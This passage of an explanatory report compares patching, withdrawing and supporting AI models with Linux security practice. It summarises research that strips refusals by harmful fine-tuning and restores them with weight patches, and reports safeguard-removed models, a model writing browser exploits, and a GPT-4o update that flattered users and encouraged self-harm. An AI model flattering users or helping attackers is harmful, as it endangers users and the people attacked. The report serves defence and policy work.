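RESTA compares a safe model with a single damaged copy, and the Safety Direction Adapter uses only the safe model. Li and colleagues thought a patch would work on more derivatives if its training included many degrees of damage.

Their method, TRACE, trains one adapter *φ* for each base model by alternating two steps. The first does a little more damage to a copy of the model, with weights *θ*, by training it on a mixture of harmful examples and ordinary tasks:

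*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*; harmful, tasks)

The second holds the damaged weights still and trains the adapter on refusals and ordinary tasks:

*φ* ← *φ* − *η*′∇*L*(*θ* + *φ*; refusals, tasks)

*L* measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* grows fastest, and *η* and *η*′ set the size of each step. The adapter has to keep restoring refusals as the damage gets worse. Afterwards, anyone can add it to a derivative as *D* + *φ*, without choosing a strength.

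Li and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B by training them on harmful examples, sometimes mixed with useful training in summarising, maths or database queries. The resulting derivatives gave safe answers to 1% to 20% of harmful requests. The patch raised this to 94% to 100% and changed scores on the useful tasks by no more than 1.7 points. For the Llama model, preparing the patch took about 21 minutes and applying it took 0.41 seconds, compared with 6.71 seconds for RESTA.

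The gradual damage seems essential. An adapter trained only on the undamaged model brought safety to 16%, and one trained only on the most damaged version did no better than no patch. Leaving the ordinary tasks out of either step was worse still, because the model repeated the same tokens over and over and its exam score fell to about the level of guessing.

These are the best results of any weight patch here, but they come from easier conditions than Han and Takahashi's. Li and colleagues made all their derivatives themselves, from two base models of similar size, and the test requests were plainly harmful. They left the study of needless refusals to later research, although every refusal in the patch's training data was the same sentence. They also assumed that a company keeps both the model and the patch on its own servers. The homework firm could do that, but a fine-tuner who publishes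 weights could not.

### When the base model has the flaw too

RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter both restore something the base model had and the derivative lost. TRACE teaches refusals directly, but only for plain requests like those in its training data. All three might help with the flaw the firm introduced, because Heron refuses nearly all plain requests for the recipe. They are unlikely to help much with the quiz flaw, because Heron itself has little resistance to restore.

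To repair an inherited flaw, the firm needs Heron 1.1's outputs or its weights. It could collect Heron 1.1's refusals of quiz requests and train a prefix to imitate them, or it could replace the old base model with Heron 1.1 and fine-tune that on the firm's homework data.

Repeating the fine-tuning on Heron 1.1 is the most thorough repair a fine-tuner can make, and the most expensive. The firm must still have its data, pay for the computing and test the new model as carefully as the old one. It may also reintroduce the second flaw. If the homework data weakened Heron's ability to refuse, it will probably weaken Heron 1.1's too. The firm would therefore need to run both the quiz test and the plain test on the new model.

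Lin and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, offer a shortcut. They subtract the old base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and add the difference to the new base. If *N* is Heron 1.1, the new homework helper is

*D*′ = *N* + (*D* − *H*)

Researchers used this method to move the fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B without any more training. The result scored 10.7 percentage points higher than the base Llama 3.1 model on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and beat Meta's instruction-trained version. It was also a better starting point for further fine-tuning, so the firm might need only a short round of extra training. The GPQA score doesn't show whether the model's refusals carry over, so the firm would have to check that itself.

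The same sum can be written as *D*′ = *D* + (*N* − *H*), which adds the difference between Heron and Heron 1.1 to the old homework helper. Debian's maintainers have to choose between moving to the new upstream version and backporting its fix to the old one. With this arithmetic on weights, both choices produce the same model.

The result depends instead on how much else changed in Heron 1.1. If its developer only retrained Heron briefly to refuse the quiz, *N* − *H* contains little besides the repair. If Heron 1.1 also includes six months of other improvements, the firm gets all of those too, along with whatever effect they have on its homework training. Heron's developer could make everyone's work easier by releasing the repair separately.

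The sum works only if the two versions have tables of the same size, and it may still fail if training has made their weights very different. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes how to move fine-tuning to a new release without the original data or further training. When the releases have different numbers of layers, it suggests removing redundant layers from one or repeating the last block of the other. It also warns that people need to keep checking models after such updates, which applies to every method in this section.

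### The closest thing to a backport

A learned prefix trained on Heron 1.1's refusals is the closest of these repairs to a backport. It copies one behaviour from the new version without changing the old model's weights, and it is easy to remove. The Safety Direction Adapter is more like Debian's repair of OpenSSL, which restored what Debian had removed by mistake.

The likeness ends when somebody has to check the fix. Nobody can read 204,800 numbers and work out why an attack no longer succeeds, so the firm can only send more requests and count the failures. If a patched model refuses all 320 requests, its true failure rate on requests of the same kind could still be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the model would give out the recipe about nine times if pupils sent a thousand such requests. The test doesn't measure the failure rate for other kinds of request, such as the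 crossword.

Patches for models also combine badly. A Debian package can contain dozens of separate fixes, and the maintainer normally expects them to work together. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix to stop Llama-2-7B from producing toxic language and another to reduce gender bias, then combined them in several ways. With no prefix, every prompt in their toxicity test produced at least one toxic answer in 25 tries. The toxicity prefix alone reduced that to 43% of prompts. Averaging the two prefixes raised it back to 100%, and placing one after the other gave 83%, even though the researchers had trained the second to work with the first.

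Arif and colleagues got their best result, 58%, from a single prefix trained on toxicity and then on bias, with old toxicity examples mixed into the later training. When they added a third task, refusing harmful requests, the toxicity figure rose to 85%. Their experiments suggest that each new patch partly undoes the earlier ones, although they call the patches "composable".

The homework firm has two flaws to repair, so it already faces this problem. It should probably train one prefix on both quiz and plain requests, mixed with plenty of harmless chemistry questions. When the next flaw turns up, it should replace that prefix with one trained on all three sets of requests, rather than add a second, and repeat every test the old prefix passed.

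## Delivering the fix and withdrawing the flawed version

The homework firm now has a prefix that passes its tests, and Heron's developer has released Heron 1.1. Neither fix protects anyone until it reaches the machines that run the flawed model. Linux distributions solved this delivery problem so long ago that most of their users never think about it.

### How an update reaches a Debian machine

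Debian publishes a fixed package in an archive that its users' machines already check. The archive's index lists each package's version number and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Debian signs the index, and the download tool, apt, verifies the signature with a key that came with the system. Apt then checks that the downloaded package's hash matches the one in the index.

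Because of these checks, users can safely get packages from a mirror (a server where a university or company keeps a copy of the archive) even if they know nothing about its owner. The signed index for security updates also has an expiry date, which stops an attacker from keeping a machine vulnerable indefinitely by sending it an old but correctly signed index.

The fixed package has a higher version number than the flawed one, so apt treats it as a replacement and overwrites the old files. Many administrators let a program called unattended-upgrades do this every day. Others read the emailed advisory and install the update themselves. An update may also require a restart. A machine with the Copy Fail update installed was normally still vulnerable until somebody rebooted it.

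Debian can't make anyone update, and it can't take a flawed package back. If it removes a package from the archive, the copies on users' machines keep working. Debian's public snapshot service also keeps old versions of packages, including vulnerable ones. This does little harm, because almost everyone who runs a server wants the repaired version.

### Three ways to get a model

Someone who downloads Heron from a host gets a set of files and may never hear from the developer again. Zingg and colleagues note that users can check hashes and signatures to make sure that nobody has tampered with the weights, so models can match Linux packages in that respect. But the user's machine gets no notice when a newer version exists.

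Hugging Face keeps a history of the files in each model's repository, so the developer could upload Heron 1.1 to the same repository as the old version. Software that loads the model by name would then usually fetch the new files the next time it started, unless its author had pinned it to one revision. Careful companies do pin it, for much the same reason that Debian's users prefer backports.

Developers often publish a new version on its own page, so anything that uses the old page keeps using the old version. The developer can link the old page to the new one, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests grouping related models in a collection. But only people who come back to look will see the link or the collection. An uploader can also gate a model, requiring people to accept conditions and share their contact details before downloading it.

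Other people run models on their own computers with a program such as Ollama, which has its own library of models. The program may update itself, but a model stays the same until the user downloads it again. The program's maker could have it compare each model's hash with a public list of hashes of flawed models and show a warning when it finds a match. That would be fairly close to what apt does, but a hash identifies only exact copies. Anyone who quantised Heron again with different settings would produce a file that wasn't on the list.

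Inference providers can deliver a fix and withdraw a flawed version most easily. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran only on its own service, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed.

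Customers have to trust a provider that can replace its model. Zingg and colleagues point out that customers can't inspect the model and can only judge from its answers whether the provider has swapped it for another. If a homework helper suddenly became worse at maths, a school might not know why. Providers should therefore publish an advisory when they replace a model, even if customers don't have to do anything.

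| Channel | Who can notify users | Who can replace the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The uploader or the host, on the model's page; the uploader by email if the model was gated | The uploader, for future downloads | The uploader or the host, for future downloads |
| Program that runs local copies | The program's maker, through the program | The user, by downloading it again | The library's operator, for future downloads; the user, for the copy already on the machine |
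| Inference provider | The provider, by writing to its customers | The provider, for everyone at once | The provider, for everyone at once |

The three-person firm runs its homework helper on its own servers, so it could switch every school to the repaired version in an evening. If it had sent the weights to the schools, it would have to persuade each school's technician to install the repaired ones.

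### Copies that survive a withdrawal

Removing a model from a host only stops people downloading it from there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a developer can't roll back an open-weight release, but that stopping downloads can still slow its spread. The developer can also offer a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner.

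Withdrawing a model sometimes barely slows its spread. In May 2025 Civitai, a host used mostly for image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before the removals. Users organised to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice helps when people intend to comply, but in this case it also gave users time to copy the models.

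Removing a model from one host doesn't remove it from others either. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malicious files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that the five were downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. A copy of one was still available from Ollama. By contrast, a Debian mirror normally drops a removed package the next time it copies the main archive.

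Files can also remain on a user's own disk. CERT/CC, CERT's coordination centre, described a flaw in software for loading models that saved a file from a malicious repository even if the user had refused to trust it. The supplier had no patch at the time, so CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the folder holding these files from time to time. That advisory concerned ordinary code, and nobody sends a similar one to people who have an old copy of Heron in the same folder.

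An uploader may not even have the right to call copies back. According to ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face*, people who publish a model there give every other user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and adapt it. (ConductAtlas is an independent service that monitors companies' terms.)

### When the user doesn't want the fix

An administrator who patches a server protects that server. The patch may also protect other people, since criminals use unpatched machines to attack strangers. The server's owner doesn't want that to happen and has no reason to refuse the update.

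Suppose someone downloads Heron to make the toxic gas and use it on a neighbour. The neighbour needs the fix but can't install it on the downloader's computer, and the downloader will keep the old version. This also happens with ordinary software. Some owners of games consoles avoid updates so that they can keep using a flaw to run unofficial programs. This reduces console makers' control over their machines but doesn't physically harm anyone.

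Many safety flaws hurt the people using the model, who would want them fixed. The GPT-4o update was one example, and another would be a version of Heron that tells a teacher to mix two cleaning products that are dangerous together. Developers can deliver fixes for such flaws much as Debian does. If they warn users and make the fix easy to install, most users will probably install it.

The homework helper is a mixed case. A pupil who asks for the recipe on purpose is misusing the model and would prefer it to stay broken. But the pupil has only a chat window, while the firm has the weights and wants the fix, so the firm can repair the helper against the pupil's wishes. Whether an update works therefore depends more on whether the person who controls the weights wants it than on who is harmed. The same quiz flaw can be fixed on the firm's servers and on a well-meaning teacher's laptop, but not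 on the laptop of someone who wants to make the gas.

Potential victims can sometimes protect themselves instead. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, cited this as evidence that the danger was real. It is, but people who have installed the fix for a known browser flaw are safe from attacks on that flaw, whichever model the attacker used. For this kind of misuse, quick browser updates could make up for some of the model updates that attackers won't install.

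Nothing similar would help the neighbour, or someone whose photograph a stranger has altered. The person in the photograph may never have used an AI model. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology platforms, gave nine leading image-editing models an artificial picture of a person and asked them to make the person topless. It used one plain request and no tricks, and seven of the models complied.

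### What Hugging Face bans and removes

Hugging Face has rules against harmful models. The text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* bans content that is designed to damage or break into systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. The policy also bans sexual content made without consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation material or material that supports terrorism.

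If someone breaks the rules, Hugging Face can remove the model, disable access to it or suspend the account. It can also leave the model up but make it less prominent, which ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) records as a separate measure. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes intermediate steps, such as asking the uploader to gate the model or make it private, or showing visitors a warning pop-up. Hugging Face prefers to let users and uploaders settle disputes between themselves, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says the company will intervene "only when necessary".

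These measures suit a model built to do harm. Heron's developer tried to build a safe one and didn't design it to give away the recipe, so the ban on harmful designs probably doesn't cover it. The ban doesn't cover the hobbyist's merge either, although thousands of people may download that merge after the flaw is public. Hugging Face could still add a warning to the merge's page, but it would have to decide that an unrepaired flaw justifies one.

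Even deliberate cases are hard to classify. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models, about 0.2% of its total, with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there at the time of the report. Han and Takahashi's audit suggests that such labels are a poor guide to how dangerous each model is, and the count misses any model whose uploader didn't use the tags.

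In early October, Hugging Face took down one of these models, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The site still hosted other models from the same uploader with their safeguards removed, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's tests. It also still hosted other people's models that were advertised for attacks. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed that model and left the others, and got no answer.

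The wording of the policy may explain the removal, since a model advertised for attacks comes much closer to being designed for crime than one that merely lacks safeguards. But then Hugging Face should have removed the other models advertised the same way. If it acts only on the name, uploaders can avoid the rule by choosing a less explicit one. Hugging Face has faced complaints of inconsistency before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden had stayed up.

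People disagree about whether Hugging Face should remove all such models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for making them, says the models just answer whatever people ask, and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that they help defenders investigate flaws. But Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that they attract criminals. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

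Hugging Face has its own reason to value models that it can run without anyone's permission. AI agents attacked the company in 2026, and *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safeguards of American models hindered its staff when they tried to analyse the attack. They ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines instead, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The episode is good evidence for letting defenders have open weights, but weaker evidence for offering everyone versions with the safeguards removed, because a host could restrict access to those versions and ask people who they are.

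Woodward also seems right that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but that a ready-made download makes it much easier for everyone else. Withdrawing the download would at least deter people who can't or won't remove the safeguards themselves.

### What the scanners look for

Hugging Face is stricter about malicious code. It began scanning some files in 2021, and the security company Protect AI now checks models as well. *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says that users can see the results before they download. OODA Loop's *Hackers have uploaded thousands of malicious files to Hugging Face repository* mentions a model falsely presented as coming from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. The model contained code for stealing passwords. People downloaded it thousands of times before somebody noticed, and Hugging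 Face then deleted it.

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that none of the platform's scanners flagged, apparently because their maker had compressed the files in an unusual format. A better scanner could catch that trick, but it wouldn't find Heron's quiz flaw, because Heron's files contain no malicious code. To find that flaw, a host would have to run the model and read its answers.

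That may be practical in some cases. In August 2026 AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tested whether applications on Hugging Face would undress people, and it found some that did. To test Heron's 4,000 derivatives with the homework firm's 200 requests, a host would have to generate and judge 800,000 answers. That is a large job, but a company worth billions of dollars could probably do it. Most of the difficulty would be in finding the derivatives, since so few name their base.

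### Distribution, mirror or code-hosting site?

People will expect a host to fix flawed models if it is like a distribution, but will expect very little of it if it is like a mirror. Hugging Face performs some of the functions of both.

Hugging Face is not much like a Linux distribution. Debian checks each package before admitting it, builds it, and has volunteers who can repair it if its maintainer disappears. Hugging Face lets people upload models without that kind of review. If a hobbyist uploads a merged model and later stops answering messages, Hugging Face's staff don't retrain it, and they couldn't do that kind of repair for millions of models.

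The owner of a mirror copies somebody else's entire archive without choosing individual packages, but Hugging Face ranks models, scans them, warns about them and removes some. It also runs models. AI Forensics (2026) describes Spaces, demonstrations that let people use a model in their browser without installing anything, and Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* cover free and paid services that include running hosted models for customers. In those cases Hugging Face is an inference provider and can switch off a flawed model for everyone who uses it there.

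Hugging Face most resembles a code-hosting site such as GitHub, where anyone can publish a program and the site removes some of what breaks its rules. But GitHub seems to do more about flaws. It keeps a database of advisories, compares it with the list of components in each project, and alerts the owners of projects that use a vulnerable version. Hugging Face could do the same with its family trees of models, at least for derivatives that name their base. The alert wouldn't repair anything, but the three-person firm would know that its model needed fixing.

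GitHub also lets researchers report a flaw privately to a project that has switched the feature on. Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to its *Moderation*. If the student had reported the quiz flaw this way, everyone could have read the questions before Heron's developer had a fix.

Hugging Face may soon belong to NVIDIA, which also makes models. In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that NVIDIA had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the purchase still needed regulators' approval, although Stokel-Walker wrote of it as if it had already happened. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of an important route by which AI models reach users, according to Stan (2026)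 in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

NVIDIA has promised to keep the platform open to everyone's models and says it can help improve safety and model evaluation. It has released more than 500 models there, and as both developer and host, it could easily warn people who had built on its models. It would also have to decide how prominently to warn about flaws in its own models and its competitors'. It has already argued that such flaws shouldn't normally get CVE numbers.

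### Safeguards before release

Nobody can recall weights from a person who wants to misuse them, so a developer's best chance to prevent misuse is before release. This is a strong argument for spending more on safeguards at that stage, even when later repairs would be cheaper for users who cooperate.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that this resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also discarded many harmless documents.

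Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can keep a model from learning a whole field of science or engineering, but has been less successful with narrow topics or with habits such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering didn't work in one test on gpt-oss. Heron's recipe is probably too narrow a topic to filter, and removing all of chemistry would make the model useless for homework. Hacking is likewise difficult to filter because people who defend computers need much of the same knowledge as people who attack them.

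Developers can also train a model to resist later changes, but others can undo current methods in minutes. Developers can release a filter with the weights, but anyone can switch it off. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks such filters are useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want to build them into products. The homework firm would have welcomed one with Heron.

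Before releasing the weights, a developer can let outside testers fine-tune the model as an attacker would and see how much harm the altered model could do. Tests that only send requests to the finished model can't measure this. If the potential harm is too great, the developer can keep the weights private.

A staged release is less drastic. Heron's developer could have offered the model only through its own service for the first few months, when anyone could report flaws and the developer could still replace the model for every user at once. Fine-tuners and researchers who need the weights would have had to wait. If the student had found the quiz flaw during that time, there would have been no derivatives to repair. But a three-month wait would still have missed any flaw that took six months to find, and people can make 4,000 derivatives in a year once they have the weights.

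## Setting a support period and paying for it

Developers won't find every flaw before they release a model, so someone has to keep fixing it while people use it. Nobody can do that for every old version forever. Linux distributions announce a support period in advance, so users can plan to move to a newer release before support ends.

### Who pays for Debian's later years

Brockmeier reports that Debian's security team supports each stable release for three years, and that a separate long-term support (LTS) project supplies updates for two more. A new stable release comes out roughly every two years, so two or three usually need support at once. In January 2026 these were Debian 11, 12 and 13. Doubling the support period would mean checking each flaw in about twice as many versions.

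The LTS project pays its contributors with money that a company called Freexian collects from sponsors. In January 2026 it paid 20 people, who released 33 advisories covering 216 CVE numbers. The sponsors include Toshiba, the University of Oxford, CERN and Copenhagen Airports, and several have paid for more than ten years. They presumably have old Debian machines that they would rather not upgrade every three years. Anyone can install the updates without paying.

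Some of this work goes beyond patching. LTS contributor Sylvain Beucler looked into p7zip, an abandoned variant of the 7-Zip compression program, and considered moving Debian's users to 7-Zip itself. But 7-Zip's developers don't reveal which of their changes fix which flaws, so backporting a single fix is difficult.

Henrique advises people to upgrade after five years. Those who can't may get up to five more years of updates from Freexian's commercial extension. Freexian gives these updates to everyone, but it chooses which packages and processors to cover based on its customers' requests. For Debian 9, it supports the base system and three types of processor, and other packages may get no updates. Someone who hasn't paid can therefore use the extension safely only if a paying customer needs the same software.

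Canonical employs its own staff to maintain Ubuntu. Under Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*, at least two senior members of its kernel team must approve a patch before it goes into a stable kernel. The site that hosts Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* advertises ten years of security maintenance. Everyone gets the first five years for Ubuntu's long-term releases, and the rest require a subscription, which is free for personal use on a few machines. Customers pay for the later years of both systems, but an Ubuntu subscriber deals with one company throughout.

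### The flood of 2026

These arrangements came under strain in 2026, when people began using AI to search the Linux kernel's 40 million lines of code for flaws. For several years each kernel release had fixed about 500 CVEs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, the count passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with Linux 7.2.

The kernel's security team also received five to ten private reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). In May, Linus Torvalds called the team's mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable".

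The number of CVEs listed in Debian's kernel advisories varies enormously, so a high count may not mean an emergency. The 29 September advisory listed 1,313, according to Pixel Magazine's *Debian 13 soma 1.313 falhas no kernel e obriga a atualizar já* (2026). Debian's *DSA-6477-1*, from a few weeks earlier, listed 13. The 8 November advisory listed three, according to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans le noyau Linux de Debian* (2026), a French government notice.

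Debian's volunteers base their kernel packages on upstream's stable versions, which already contain the fixes, so one new package can deal with a thousand entries at once. They have to build and test that package whether it covers three entries or a thousand, so they didn't do a hundred times as much work in September as they had for the earlier advisory.

The CVE count also overstates the danger. The kernel project has issued its own CVE numbers since 2024, and it assigns them freely. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical's explanation that the kernel developers think almost any bug affecting a running system could be a vulnerability. Most of the recent entries are low-priority or concern obsolete drivers, and a flaw in a driver rarely matters on a machine that never loads it. Henrique told his DebConf25 audience to worry less about newly discovered flaws than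 about machines that nobody has updated for a long time.

The CVE count understates the work in one respect, because it leaves out the reports and patches that someone has to read before finding that they don't matter. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team handled for the next version, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

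The kernel developers have responded partly by supporting less code. Earlier in the year they deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an outdated kind of digital phone line. The deleted code had contained dozens of flaws.

Canonical has tried to deliver fixes faster. It used to run four-week cycles for ordinary kernel updates and two-week cycles for urgent security fixes, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). For the Copy Fail vulnerability, it started a security cycle early, on 3 May, and in the meantime sent users an update that disabled the vulnerable part of the kernel.

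In September Canonical merged the two schedules into one two-week cycle. A new cycle starts every week, so a new kernel comes out every week. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule*, Canonical builds the kernel and checks that it starts in the first week, then tests it thoroughly on many kinds of hardware in the second. Customers in a hurry can take the kernel after the first week, but they accept the risk of faults that the second week would have caught. Canonical also aims to publish a safe workaround, if one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public.

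### What it costs to keep your own version

A company that changes an open source program and keeps the changed version to itself has a private fork. Whenever the original project releases a new version, the company has to adapt its changes to that version or fall behind. A fine-tuner faces much the same choice with each new version of the base model.

In *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, a report for the Linux Foundation, Lawson (2026) estimates that private forks cost an organisation an average of $258,000 per release cycle. (The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open source projects.) The estimate is based on a 2025 survey with 236 respondents. On average, an organisation had 86 private forks and spent 60 hours on each per cycle. Lawson valued the total of 5,160 hours at $50 an hour.

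The average hides a very wide range:

| Employees | Private forks | Hours per fork | Cost per release cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 249 | 7 | 21 | $7,350 |
| 250 to 4,999 | 89 | 56 | $249,200 |
| More than 5,000 | 136 | 82 | $557,600 |

The hours cover all maintenance, so security fixes account for only part of the cost. But $50 an hour is a typical developer's wage and leaves out the employer's other costs.

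Many companies wait for someone else to do this work. In January 2026 the Linux Foundation surveyed 843 people about the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Of the 219 manufacturers who were asked what they usually do when an open source component in their product has a flaw, 51% rely on the component's own project to release a fix, 23% patch it themselves and 5% use a version with commercial support.

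Lawson describes the 51% as relying "passively" on upstream. That may be unfair to some of them, because a company that checks for fixes every day and installs them immediately would have given the same answer. But only 34% of manufacturers said they regularly assess the security of the open source projects they use, so probably many of them aren't watching closely.

The homework firm has to do more than wait for upstream. When Heron 1.1 arrives, the firm still has to carry over its homework training and test the result, whereas a manufacturer that waits eventually gets a repaired component to put in its product.

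At the small companies' 21 hours per fork, this would take about half a week and cost $1,050 each time. The true figure for a model is probably higher, since the firm also has to pay for computing and have a person read the doubtful answers. Suppose the firm sells separate helpers for maths, chemistry and history, releases a new version of each every six months, and supports every version for two years. Repairing all 12 supported models would take 252 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's time, which a three-person firm couldn't spare often.

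Because the firm runs its own servers, it can avoid most of this work by supporting only the latest version.

Lawson recommends contributing fixes upstream, so that everyone who uses a program shares the cost of maintaining it. This helps fine-tuners less than it helps programmers. A software company may no longer need its fork once upstream accepts its change. But Heron's developer has no reason to turn Heron into a homework helper, and doing so would annoy people who use it for something else, so the firm will need its own version for as long as it sells a homework helper. It can still send upstream the requests that made its model fail, which could save other fine-tuners from discovering them on their own.

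Fine-tuners could also copy the way Debian's sponsors share costs. A dozen companies with models based on Heron 1.0 could pay one organisation to maintain tests and weight patches for Heron after its developer stops supporting it. Each company would still have to test its own model, but none would have to make a patch from scratch. The organisation might have the same trouble Beucler had with 7-Zip, though, if Heron's developer mixed safety fixes with other improvements and didn't say which were which.

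### A support statement for a model

A support statement should give the dates, the flaws it covers, the form fixes will take and what happens when support ends. Heron's developer and the homework firm would have to promise different things. The times in this draft are only suggestions.

| | Heron's developer | The homework firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two years from each version's release | The current version only, until the end of the school's contract |
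| Flaws covered | Harmful answers from Heron as released | Harmful answers from the helper, whether inherited or introduced |
| First response | Warn registered fine-tuners within a week of confirming a flaw | Filter out the dangerous requests within two days, if a filter works |
| Fix | A new version, and a separate patch containing only the repair | A repaired helper within 30 days, with failure rates before and after |
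| At the end | A notice on the download page, and the test requests for anyone who takes over | Three months' notice, then switch the helper off |

The firm's first two steps resemble Canonical's workaround followed by a tested kernel.

The two sets of dates can easily conflict. If the firm started from Heron when it was nine months old, Heron's developer will support that version for another 15 months. A school with a three-year contract would then depend on the firm alone for the last 21 months. The firm should plan to move to a newer Heron before that support ends, or sell shorter contracts.

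Both can promise to investigate reports, act by a certain date and publish the results, but neither can honestly promise a model without flaws. They should also decide how to count flaws, or they may have a list as long as the kernel's. Someone with an AI system could send the firm 1,000 versions of the quiz request in an afternoon. If one fix stops them all, the firm should count them as one flaw.

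A host can't promise repairs to models it doesn't maintain, but it could display the date each uploader has set for support to end and warn users once that date has passed. It could also warn users when a derivative's base model is no longer supported, if it knows what the base is. Without a warning, people may not notice that support has ended, because the files keep working as before.

The hobbyist who merged Heron with two other models could have written a much shorter statement: "I made this for fun and won't be fixing it." Writing this costs no money and commits the hobbyist to no further work. A teacher who read it before downloading the merge would know to look for a model that somebody maintains.

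## What the law demands of each party

The hobbyist can announce that nobody will fix the merge, but that doesn't cancel any legal duty. Whether the hobbyist has one depends on where the user lives, how the model reaches them and whether anybody is making money from it.

Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to report attacks on their digital products, but most of its other duties start in December 2027. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that first go on sale after 9 December 2026. The EU's AI Act already applies to developers of large models, but legislators have postponed its main rules for high-risk uses. The United States has no comparable federal law, so responsibility there depends mostly on contracts, state courts and a few state statutes.

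### Reporting attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) places most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a digital product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The Act applies only to commercial supply, but a product can be commercial even if it is free.

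A manufacturer that learns of an attack using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They also cover products that were already on sale.

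Heron's quiz flaw probably wouldn't trigger a report. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person used it in a system without the owner's permission. Someone who runs Heron at home and asks for the recipe is using their own system. A pupil who gets the recipe from the homework firm's servers is a harder case, because the firm gives pupils permission to use the helper, but not to get the recipe from it.

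The Act may not cover the firm. It normally covers software only if users download, install or otherwise receive it, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July. If pupils open the helper in a browser, the firm is providing a service rather than a product. If they install a phone app that sends questions to the same servers, the app is a product, and the servers count as part of it because the app wouldn't work without them. A separate EU law covers the security of cloud services, but a three-person company is normally too small for it to apply.

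### Is a file of weights software?

The European Union's definition requires software to consist of "computer code". A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explained that this can generally mean machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program uses.

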